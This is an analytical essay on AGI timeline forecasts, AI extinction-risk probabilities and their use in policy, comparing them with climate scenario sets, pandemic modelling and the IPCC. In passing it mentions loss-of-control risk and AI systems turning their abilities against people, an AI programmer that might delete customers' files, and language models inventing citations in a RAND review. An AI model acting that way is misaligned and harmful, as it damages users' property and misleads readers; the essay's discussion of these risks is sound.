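Timeline models start from trends that researchers have measured. The computing power that goes into training leading AI models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra compared the expected growth with estimates of how much computation the human brain performs, and arrived at a median date of around 2050 for AGI. If AGI needs N times as much computing power as today's systems, and the available amount grows by a factor g every year, the wait in years is

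log N ÷ log g

Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude. If computing power keeps growing fivefold a year, a 1,000-fold error moves the forecast date by only about four years. If growth slows to 50 percent a year, because companies cannot multiply their spending forever, the same error moves it by 17 years. Nobody has shown that matching the brain's computation would produce AGI.

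Task length is a more direct measure of ability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, before an AI system fails at it more than half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, this length doubled about every seven months. It reached nearly five hours with Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. At that pace, it would reach a 40-hour week after three more doublings, in about August 2027, and a 2,000-hour working year at the end of 2030. The measurements don't establish whether the ability to do tasks of a week, a year or any other length would count as AGI.

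The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, had this problem with its own model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, its researchers added a method based on how much AI speeds up programming at leading AI companies. The method predicts the arrival of an "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would sooner dismiss all its human programmers than do without it. It assumes that the gain over unaided work doubles at a steady rate, so that

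wait = doubling time × log₂((final speed-up − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the researchers, estimated a doubling time of 5 months, a present speed-up of 2 and a final speed-up of 20. These estimates give 21 months. But measurements of the present speed-up differ widely.

| Present speed-up | Where it comes from | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR experiment | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
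| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months | Spring 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 months | Autumn 2027 |

METR thinks its result is too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part in an experiment where they might have to work without it. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo had to decide how far to trust each source, and that decision alone can move the date by more than two years.

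The group also used task length and AI companies' revenue to predict the automated coder, and Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. The same person chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers admit that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. They also adjust the model's output. Brendan Halstead, for example, lowered its 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 percent because he thought the higher figure was overconfident. Their published dates are projections conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

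Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches 2 to the power of 0.8. Under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of so large an effect by then had been less than 4 percent.

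They responded partly by keeping only the model runs that matched the new estimate. Climate scientists do something similar when they discount models that simulate too much past warming. But thermometers recorded that warming, and the factor of 1.7 includes a guess about causes. METR said that an overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3 would not surprise it. With the same 80 percent share, that range gives factors from 1.2 to 2.4.

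### Timelines in 2026

| Whose estimate | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2116 |
| Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus, early 2026 | AGI by the platform's criteria | About 2033 |
| Standing panel's experts, spring 2026 | AGI in the opinion of most panel members | 2050, if before 2100 |
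| Standing panel's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI in the opinion of most panel members | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Much of the difference between these dates comes from the definitions. The Metaculus criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI, while the standing panel's are strict. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) explains that the panel's criteria require an AI system on sale to the public to beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

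The panel's date of 2050 also loses its condition easily. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is the median year if they do. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore

80% × 50% = 40%

The experts' other answers suggest that the chance doesn't reach 50 percent until about 2057. The year is approximate because the medians may come from different people.

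Timelines also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, only one of whom moved their date earlier during 2025. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. By contrast, the published range for climate sensitivity was the same in 2013 as in 1979.

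Rapid revision can mean that forecasters are responding to evidence, so it isn't necessarily a fault. People's timelines seem to be connected to their shorter-term predictions, which others can check sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster gains on AI tests.

News headlines often leave out the range. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), an article on Defense One, ran under a headline that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". Such a phrase gives the earliest date somebody considers possible, but not how likely that date is.

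### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard probabilities of extinction by AI. They say that a forecaster can convince a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, by reasoning from a reliable theory, or by asking for trust in their own judgement. Extinction by AI has no similar past cases and no theory that predicts it, so only judgement is left. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should not use judgements that reasonable people can reject to justify restricting people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models.

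They accept that experts can estimate the risk from asteroids, although no one has seen one cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate from them how often large ones occur. Physics and data from nuclear tests show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments respond, and nobody has comparable laws for either.

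Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the lack of past cases is a matter of degree. A product manager at Metaculus replied that nuclear escalation has no good reference class either, yet governments have to think about it. The manager also described Metaculus forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34 percent in mid-December 2021 to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. This example doesn't answer their argument, because Russian troops were visibly gathering at the border and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for geopolitical events.

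Carlsmith's premises form a rough theory of how one kind of catastrophe could happen, so the claim that no theory exists is also a little too strong. Evidence can support or weaken most of the premises, but nobody can derive the 40 percent from the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the reasons participants gave in the 2022 tournament and found no quantitative models behind the estimates. Neither reply, then, refutes their conclusion that the probabilities are subjective.

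Disagreement over the probability of extinction matters most when governments use the estimates in cost-benefit calculations. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction corresponds to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01 percent chance to 800,000. A costly policy could be worthwhile at the higher estimate but wasteful at the lower one, and both are within the range of informed opinion.

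Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about coercion is harder to defend. The Metaculus manager pointed out that people who avoid probabilities still make claims about the future, in words such as "negligible" that readers interpret very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a claim themselves when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected that if the risk is too uncertain to estimate, they can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but asked why policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high.

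Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. This is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't affect how large the risk is. Britain restricted people's movement in March 2020 while the fatality rate was still very uncertain, but critics could at least say which number they disputed and propose a better one. A government that relied on a bare p(doom) would give its critics much less to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against basing policy on such a number, but not for assuming that the risk is low.

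*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. People can hold that view without relying on a probability of catastrophe or agreeing on one, for example because they think nobody understands the systems well enough.

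### A young field

The RAND review attributes the weaknesses of AGI forecasting largely to immaturity. Sarma and colleagues write that the methods are at an early stage and that the field has influential models that no outsider has checked, tests that AI systems soon master, and too few resolved forecasts. They want independent researchers to scrutinize these models as severely as climate models have been. On this view, AGI forecasting is roughly where climate and pandemic modelling once were. For example, the 1979 range for climate sensitivity had no probability attached, and Imperial College published the 510,000 figure without the code behind it.

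Language models drafted most of the RAND review, while human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. The researchers report correcting invented citations and overconfident claims. At least one mistake remains. In its discussion of the 69-year gap in the AI Impacts survey, the review defines the "every task" question with words from an older survey by other researchers. This doesn't affect the judgement about maturity, which the history of the timeline models supports independently.

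The field's immaturity explains the problems with timelines better than it explains the problems with p(doom). Forecasters get new measurements of task length and programming speed every year and can use them to correct their models, as the AI Futures Project did in November 2026. Risk estimates can also improve if researchers learn how reliably developers can make AI systems safe and how well people contain failures. But the method used for asteroids needs many small events whose frequency predicts the frequency of large ones, and nobody knows whether the frequency of small AI failures predicts the chance of extinction.

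## The scenarios climate research shares and AI forecasting lacks

A forecast date for AGI combines the forecaster's views on the technology with guesses about what companies will spend and what governments will allow. Climate scientists reduce this problem by running many models on the same emissions scenarios, which separates disagreement about human choices from disagreement about physics.

### How shared scenarios work

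Each emissions scenario starts as a story about population, income, technology and climate policy. Teams that model energy and land use turn the story into figures for yearly emissions of carbon dioxide and other substances. The organisers then select one team's version as the standard, and climate modelling groups around the world run it. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe this process in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* for the seven CMIP7 scenarios, which they designed for the IPCC's next assessment report.

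Every group uses the same emissions for a given scenario, so differences between their results come from how their models represent the climate, apart from some natural variation. When one model gives different results for two scenarios, the emissions are the cause. The figures below come from 841 versions of the simple climate model that Hausfather used, which together cover the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity.

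| Scenario | What happens to emissions | Warming in 2100 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, with climate policies rolled back | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| High-to-low | High until mid-century, then cuts to net zero by 2100 | 2.8°C | 2.1–4.0°C |
| Medium-to-low | Medium until 2040, then cuts to net zero by 2100 | 2.3°C | 1.7–3.3°C |
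| Low | Cuts deep enough to keep warming likely below 2°C | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.7°C |
| Low-to-negative | Slower cuts, then very large removals of carbon dioxide | 1.7°C | 1.2–2.5°C |
| Very low | The fastest plausible cuts | 1.6°C | 1.1–2.5°C |

The middle results across the scenarios run from 1.6°C to 3.3°C. This 1.7°C spread depends on what people do, so governments can influence it. The range for the medium scenario alone, 2.2°C to 3.9°C, is equally wide, but it reflects uncertainty about how the climate responds, which only research can narrow. Without shared scenarios, a single range would mix both kinds of spread.

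Climate scientists have to decide which parts of a scenario to set in advance as human choices and which to calculate from physics. In earlier rounds of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), the organisers gave every modelling group the same concentrations of carbon dioxide in the air. That hid the uncertainty about how much carbon dioxide the oceans and forests will absorb. In CMIP7, most groups will start from emissions and calculate the concentrations themselves, so the projected warming will reflect this uncertainty.

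The separation works because the physical side needs only a few kinds of number from the human side. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a climate model needs the number of tonnes people emit but not which country emits them or why. Very different societies can also produce similar emissions. When the energy modellers tested the high scenario, a world of hostile, inward-looking countries emitted about as much as a rich world that runs on fossil fuels. The climate results therefore remain useful even if the story behind a scenario is wrong.

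The high scenario is less realistic because it leaves out the damage that warming does to farming, energy use and economic growth. Van Vuuren and colleagues asked the energy modellers to omit this damage because other researchers will use the scenarios to estimate it, and would otherwise count it twice. The economy in the high scenario therefore grows as if more than 3°C of warming did no harm, and the designers call the scenario plausible only on that assumption.

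### The dispute over probabilities

The CMIP7 designers don't say how likely any of their scenarios is. Climate researchers have argued about whether scenarios should have probabilities since 2000, when the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios without them and warned that none was a "best-guess" scenario. The IPCC's next assessment report used these scenarios to project warming of 1.4°C to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. The top of the previous range had been 3.5°C, and readers couldn't tell how seriously to take the new upper figure.

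In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), the American climate scientist Schneider argued that people need to know how likely warming is before they can combat it. He later pointed out that it is useless to tell policymakers a meteorite could destroy the Earth without giving the odds. If experts give no probabilities, readers, who know less about the subject, will pick a scenario arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely.

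Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who helped create the scenarios, replied two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted scientists to study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. They argued that societies differ fundamentally from natural systems, and that making up probabilities only disguises ignorance as expertise. Schneider answered that natural scientists also have to estimate probabilities for things they can't yet measure.

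Other researchers supplied the missing probabilities, and the IPCC (2007) reports two of the results. One group put the 90 percent range for warming at 1.1°C to 4.5°C. Another, which treated the scenarios as equally likely, got 1.7°C to 4.9°C. An obvious weakness of the second method is that it would have predicted more warming if the IPCC had written a few more high-emissions scenarios, even though nothing in the world had changed.

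As a compromise, van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, in *Uncertainty ranges for the IPCC SRES scenarios*, gave probabilities to the numbers within each story but not to the stories themselves. Income growth this century, for example, is very hard to estimate because it depends on whether countries trade freely, but it is easier to estimate for a world where they do. Even within a single story, emissions remained uncertain by about 40 percent.

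Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, suggested that analysts first look for a policy that works reasonably well in a wide range of scenarios. The analysts then calculate how probable the scenarios where it fails would have to be before another policy became the better choice. People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree that it is below that threshold. Lempert and colleagues admit that their method is also subjective, because somebody has to choose which scenarios and policies to test.

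A later survey gives some support to both sides of the original dispute. *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 66 experts, who compared pairs of possible ranges for emissions in 2100 and judged which was more likely, and by how much. The researchers calculated each expert's probabilities from these judgments. Most experts clearly did not regard all levels of emissions as equally likely. Assuming that climate policy remained mild at best, none had a middle estimate above 115 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while the highest scenario then in use reached about 126 billion. Publishing such probabilities, as Schneider wanted, would have warned readers that the highest scenario was extreme.

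But the probabilities would also have gone out of date quickly. The median of the experts' middle estimates for a world with weak climate policy was about 58 billion tonnes. Less than ten years later, CMIP7's designers made their high scenario as high as they thought plausible, and it reaches only 55 billion. Some of the specialists Ho and colleagues approached had declined to answer because they objected to giving scenarios probabilities at all.

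Detlef van Vuuren helped to write the compromise proposal and the survey study, and then led the design of the CMIP7 scenarios. He and his colleagues say they give no probabilities because the available methods need subjective judgements that many researchers don't share. But they also require every scenario to be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible, and they acknowledge that this too is "a subjective judgment". They expect people to consider the high and very low scenarios less likely than the ones in between, which amounts to a rough ranking without numbers.

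### How a worst case became "business as usual"

The climate scenario RCP8.5 shows what can happen when readers have to judge likelihood for themselves. Modellers published it in 2011 as one of four pathways for climate research. It assumes that coal use grows fivefold and carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100, which leads to nearly 5°C of warming. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, explain that emissions had risen by 30 percent in the preceding decade and that clean energy was still expensive. Even so, the modellers chose RCP8.5 to represent the high end of the scenarios without climate policy, at about the 90th percentile for emissions.

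Many researchers presented RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario, as the likely result of doing nothing. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, noted that a sizeable share of recent studies of climate damage used it and that people often called it "business as usual". Hausfather, Peters and Forster partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

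Critics questioned in 2017 whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. In 2020 Hausfather and Peters urged scientists to stop treating the worst case as the most likely one. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) defended the scenario, arguing that total emissions since it began had matched it to within 1 percent and that it was still the best match up to mid-century. That is a reasonable argument for using it to study risks in the next few decades, but it offers much less support for the scenario's later years, when most of the extra coal burning would happen.

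In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible". They cited the falling cost of renewable energy, the introduction of climate policy and recent emissions trends. On 17 May President Donald Trump posted that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", as the science magazine Eos reported.

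The post treated a conditional projection as a forecast. RCP8.5 describes how much the world would warm if emissions tripled, and the new scenarios revised the assumed emissions, not the warming that would follow from them. The highest scenarios from the three previous generations of climate modelling give 4.6°C, 4.9°C and 4.6°C of warming in 2100, and CMIP7's gives 3.3°C. Hausfather ran all four through the same climate model, so the entire drop comes from the assumed emissions. Because climate scenarios separate human choices from physics, it was possible to answer the charge precisely. The post still exploited a real mistake, since researchers had spent years describing a worst case as the normal course of events.

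Some people drew the opposite conclusion and credited climate policy with the entire improvement. The new medium scenario is about 1.7°C cooler in 2100 than RCP8.5. But RCP8.5 was never the likely outcome, so Hausfather, Peters and Forster compared the medium scenario with the average of many published scenarios without new climate policy, which was about 3.5°C. They used a provisional value of 2.8°C for the medium scenario, which gives

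3.5°C − 2.8°C = 0.7°C

as the real progress from policy and cheaper technology. The other 1.0°C only corrects the mistake of starting from a worst case. With the final value of 2.9°C, the same subtraction would give 0.6°C.

Nobody can observe a world without climate policy, so the split is an estimate. The research group Climate Action Tracker lowered its projection of warming under existing policies from 3.6°C in 2015 to 2.6°C in 2026, which suggests a larger improvement of 1.0°C. Both improvements are still well below 1.7°C.

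### Scenario sets for AI

Governments and research groups have also written scenarios for AI. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets out four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It scores the resulting systems from 1 to 5 on nine kinds of ability, such as language, creativity and handling objects. According to the OECD, the paper contributed to the International AI Safety Report.

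*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, has five scenarios that differ on six uncertainties. The Office made a first set in 2023 from five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative. The 2026 update added the effect on jobs as the sixth uncertainty.

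| | CMIP7 | OECD paper | Government Office for Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| What differs between them | Emissions and land use | What AI systems can do | Capability, access, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation |
| Main end date | 2100 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Role of policy | Ranges from rollback to rapid strengthening | Doesn't define the scenarios | The UK government takes no action |
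| Probabilities | None | None | None |

Other scenario sets divide up the future differently. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* has five scenarios with two endings each. In one of them, Plateau, AI runs into technical limits and never becomes generally intelligent, while Europe benefits from a slump in American investment. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines faster or slower AI progress with a workforce that is more or less ready for it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is a single story with two endings. It describes in detail how AI might come to automate AI research, but it offers no alternative in which progress slows early.

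AI scenarios therefore resemble climate ones in lacking probabilities, and Hobbs and colleagues give much the same reason for this as the climate researchers. They found too little evidence to rule out any of their four scenarios, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict progress.

The AI scenarios cover a much shorter period, but events can still overtake them quickly. In the OECD paper's scenario where progress slows, AI systems in 2030 can do clearly defined tasks that would take a person hours or days. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that in February 2026, the month the OECD paper appeared, leading systems could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time. On that measure, AI had reached the level of the slow scenario about four years early. The measure covers only software, so AI may still have been behind the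 scenario in other kinds of work.

The most important difference from climate research is that AI forecasters have no set of scenarios that they all use. Climate modelling groups all run the same set, so anyone can compare their results. AI forecasters can't simply combine results that rest on different assumptions. The Government Office for Science wants British government departments to treat its five scenarios as a common starting point, which is a step towards a shared set.

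Suppose one economist estimates how many jobs would disappear in the OECD paper's scenario where progress continues, and another gets a much lower number for the British scenario called Augmented Growth. The OECD paper defines its scenario by what AI can do, while Augmented Growth already assumes that labour markets adapt and that many new jobs appear. The British set also contains a scenario with the same level of AI capability, Transformation Economy, in which job losses are widespread. The second economist may also have a more optimistic theory of how labour markets work, but nobody could tell how much of the gap between the estimates came from the economics and how much from the scenarios, and an average of the two would describe neither scenario.

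In March 2020, the Imperial College and London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine teams both projected an epidemic without control measures, so researchers could trace the difference between their death tolls to the fatality rate. Later in the pandemic, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub gave many modelling teams the same scenarios.

Estimates of AI risk also depend on incompatible assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel fixed the speed of AI progress but left government action open, while the Delphi study fixed the level of mitigation but left the speed open. Converting one set of figures into the other would require information the respondents never gave.

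### Whether AI could have an equivalent

Comparing AI timelines requires shared scenarios that specify the causes of progress, such as spending and computing power. A common set that fixed the wrong things would be less useful than CMIP7. The OECD paper's scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030, which is what a timeline is supposed to predict. Similarly, a climate scenario that specified 3°C of warming would give modellers the result their models are meant to calculate. Scenarios defined by capability are still suitable for studying the effects of a given level of AI, such as unemployment or cyberattacks.

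Computing power is the closest AI equivalent to tonnes of carbon dioxide. Researchers can measure it, companies and governments can influence it, and several timeline models already use it as an input. But it determines the outcome much less fully than emissions do. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, while two companies can train very different systems with the same computing power if one has better methods or takes more care over safety.

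AI progress also creates a feedback loop, because AI speeds up AI research. The CMIP7 scenarios deliberately leave out a similar loop, in which warming damages the economy and so changes emissions. AI forecasters can't leave theirs out, because disagreement about it is one of the main reasons their timelines differ. A common scenario could fix the growth of computing power and leave each forecaster to estimate how much AI speeds up research. But if AI also made companies much richer, they would buy more computers, and the fixed growth rate would become less believable.

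Choosing a baseline is also difficult. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on extinction probabilities, a reader argued that making an AI system controllable is part of making it useful. A company that sells an AI programmer has to stop it from deleting customers' files, whether or not anyone there worries about extinction. If nobody worked on control, few people would use AI, so that scenario is a poor baseline for measuring what safety work achieves. A coal-fired power station, by contrast, can generate electricity without capturing its carbon dioxide.

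The argument is sound but limited, because climate researchers have a similar problem. Hausfather, Peters and Forster point out that solar power became cheap partly because Germany and Japan subsidised it and China invested heavily in it. Even people who don't care about the climate now buy solar panels because they are cheap. To describe a world without climate policy, a modeller has to guess what solar panels would have cost if those subsidies and investments had not been made.

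The CMIP7 designers dropped the no-policy baseline. Researchers can instead measure a new policy against the medium scenario, which keeps the policies of 2025 and excludes promises not backed by policy. AI forecasters could similarly pick a date and assume that the safety rules in force that day stay unchanged, so they wouldn't need to imagine AI without any safety work.

AI forecasters would have to decide how to treat safety tests that no law requires and that companies could stop at any time. The baseline would also soon be out of date. If forecasters had fixed the rules on 1 June 2026, they would have missed the US suspension of access to two Anthropic models eleven days later. The CMIP7 designers held their first meeting in June 2023 and released the emissions data in September 2026. AI forecasters would need a much faster procedure, probably with a new baseline every year.

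The comment is also compatible with a baseline that includes very little safety work. A system can be controllable enough to sell without being safe in every situation, and Carlsmith's third premise concerns this gap. Forecasters could therefore describe a world where companies do only the safety work their customers will pay for. This baseline would be closer to the old no-policy scenarios and would require just as much guesswork about a world nobody has seen.

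### A small grid for AI

A modest version of a shared AI scenario set might combine two rates of growth in computing power with two levels of safety regulation. In the slow case, the computing power that companies use to train leading models grows by half every year until the end of 2030. In the fast case, it grows fivefold every year, roughly as it has in the recent past. Over four years the difference is enormous:

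1.5⁴ ≈ 5 times, compared with 5⁴ = 625 times

For regulation, either the rules in force on 1 January 2027 stay unchanged until 2030, or governments add a requirement that developers pass independent safety tests before releasing a new model. Each respondent would then estimate, for each of the four cases, the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. The percentages below are invented to show how the grid works.

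| | Rules stay unchanged | Independent tests become compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power grows by half a year | 2%: the risk if growth slows and governments add nothing | 1%: the risk if growth slows and developers must pass the tests |
| Computing power grows fivefold a year | 10%: the risk if growth stays fast and governments add nothing | 4%: the risk if growth stays fast and developers must pass the tests |

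Each figure would be a conditional projection. The 10 percent includes the respondent's uncertainty about how capable the resulting systems would be, how hard it is to make them safe and what will happen after 2030. It excludes uncertainty about computing power and regulation before then, because the scenario fixes both. A respondent who gave these answers would expect the tests to reduce the risk by 6 percentage points if growth stays fast, but by only 1 point if it slows.

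The grid would also show where people really disagree. Imagine two respondents who both accept all four figures and think that growth and regulation are independent of each other. The first gives fast growth a chance of 80 percent and compulsory tests a chance of 25 percent. The second gives fast growth 40 percent and compulsory tests 75 percent. Their overall forecasts are

0.2 × (0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 1%) + 0.8 × (0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 4%) ≈ 7%

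0.6 × (0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 1%) + 0.4 × (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 4%) ≈ 3%

The first person sounds more than twice as worried, although both agree on how dangerous AI would be in each case. They differ only about investment and politics, so further AI safety research would not bring their numbers together.

The rules in such a grid would have to be compatible with its other assumptions. The IPCC told users of its 2000 scenarios not to combine the population of one with the economy of another, because the result might be inconsistent. Similarly, a strict legal limit on training could not coexist with fivefold growth in computing power. Compulsory tests before release could coexist with that growth, although they might still discourage some investment.

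People would have to fill in the grid for risk figures by judgement, much as Bamber and colleagues' ice-sheet experts did for 2°C and 5°C of warming. Two respondents who gave 2 percent and 20 percent for the same case would know that they disagreed about the danger itself, but they couldn't tell why from the grid. The grid would probably work better for timelines, because researchers whose models use computing power as an input could run them on the same two growth rates and look for the equations that make their dates differ.

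## Assessment bodies for climate, pandemics and AI

If one specialist puts a risk at 2 percent and another puts it at 20 percent, a government needs somebody to examine their reasons. The IPCC has done this for climate change since 1988. Two international groups now publish assessments of AI, although people often say that AI has no equivalent of the IPCC. These groups resemble the IPCC more in their membership than in how they treat numbers.

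### How the IPCC agrees on a figure

The IPCC reviews published studies and does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists write a draft, and other experts comment on it. The IPCC (2026) invited experts to comment on the first draft of the physical science part of its Seventh Assessment Report from 10 August to 2 October. Governments comment on later drafts, then meet the scientists to approve a short Summary for Policymakers line by line. Every government present has to accept each sentence, and the scientists make sure it still agrees with the full report.

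IPCC scientists describe their findings in calibrated language, using words such as "likely" for set probability ranges and stating their confidence separately. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the rules.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
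| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen. Confidence is a judgement of how well the evidence supports a finding, and it isn't given as a percentage. The scientists rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". For example, somebody who has tossed a coin a thousand times can have very high confidence that it is about as likely as not to land heads. The guidance forbids using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance, so somebody who knows nothing about the coin can't use the phrase.

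The Sixth Assessment Report used both the likelihood and confidence scales for climate sensitivity. It called a value between 2°C and 5°C very likely, with high confidence in the lower limit and medium confidence in the upper one. Readers can tell from this that new research is more likely to change the upper limit than the lower one.

The guidance also tells scientists when to withhold a number. If they poorly understand what determines a quantity, or can't measure it, they should describe the evidence and the level of agreement without assigning a confidence level. If they know the direction of a change but not its size, they should state their confidence in the direction. They should give a probability only when their confidence in it is high or very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it, and suggest that everyone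 write down their own estimate before the discussion starts.

Scientists don't always follow these rules well. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes complaints that scientists used the vocabulary inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the differences between its scales are unclear. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, by Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), proposes a way to trace each confidence rating back to systematic reviews of the evidence. One of those colleagues is Mastrandrea, who was lead author of the guidance sixteen years earlier.

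### Pandemic advice at speed

No international panel reviewed the COVID-19 projections before governments acted on them. In Britain, the estimates went through two national advisory groups. SPI-M, which specialises in modelling epidemics, compared the modellers' results and wrote statements of what the modellers agreed on. Its members included teams from Imperial College and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. SPI-M reported to the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brings together scientists to advise ministers during a crisis.

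SAGE's assessment took days, whereas the IPCC's take years, but the public couldn't see it at first. The government didn't publish SAGE's minutes until the end of May 2020, more than two months after the Imperial report. Until then, outsiders could read the report's figure of 510,000 deaths but not how the government's other advisers had judged it.

SPI-M later did something closer to the IPCC's work when it combined estimates from several teams into a range for R, the average number of people each infected person was infecting at that time. The government published this range regularly from May 2020. SPI-M could produce it quickly because all the teams were estimating the same quantity, and they could soon spot a bad estimate from new data on cases and hospital admissions. The pandemic is therefore a precedent for agreeing on a figure within days, but only for a narrow quantity that many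 people were measuring.

### Two international reports on AI

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for a shared scientific assessment of AI. The first edition appeared in January 2025. The second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chairs the project, and more than 30 people wrote the text. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to a panel, and the countries listed include China but not the United States. The panel gave only technical feedback on the drafts, and the writers had the final say.

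The contributors disagree sharply about the risk. Narayanan, a senior adviser, and Kapoor, one of the writers, have criticized extinction probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton, another senior adviser, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

Bengio and colleagues give no percentage for how likely people are to lose control of AI. They describe a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity" and report that some experts find human extinction plausible. Others think AI systems will never be capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different views on what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people, and where companies will deploy them. This breakdown is more useful than a range of probabilities alone, because it shows what kind of evidence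 might narrow the disagreement.

The second *International AI Safety Report* adopts the OECD's four scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and calls all of them plausible, without giving probabilities. The first report (2025) said only that some experts thought severe dangers were decades away while others expected them within a few years.

The second report does quote probabilities for narrower questions. In a pilot study, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20 percent that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, while superforecasters gave 8 percent. Bengio and colleagues don't choose between the two numbers or combine them.

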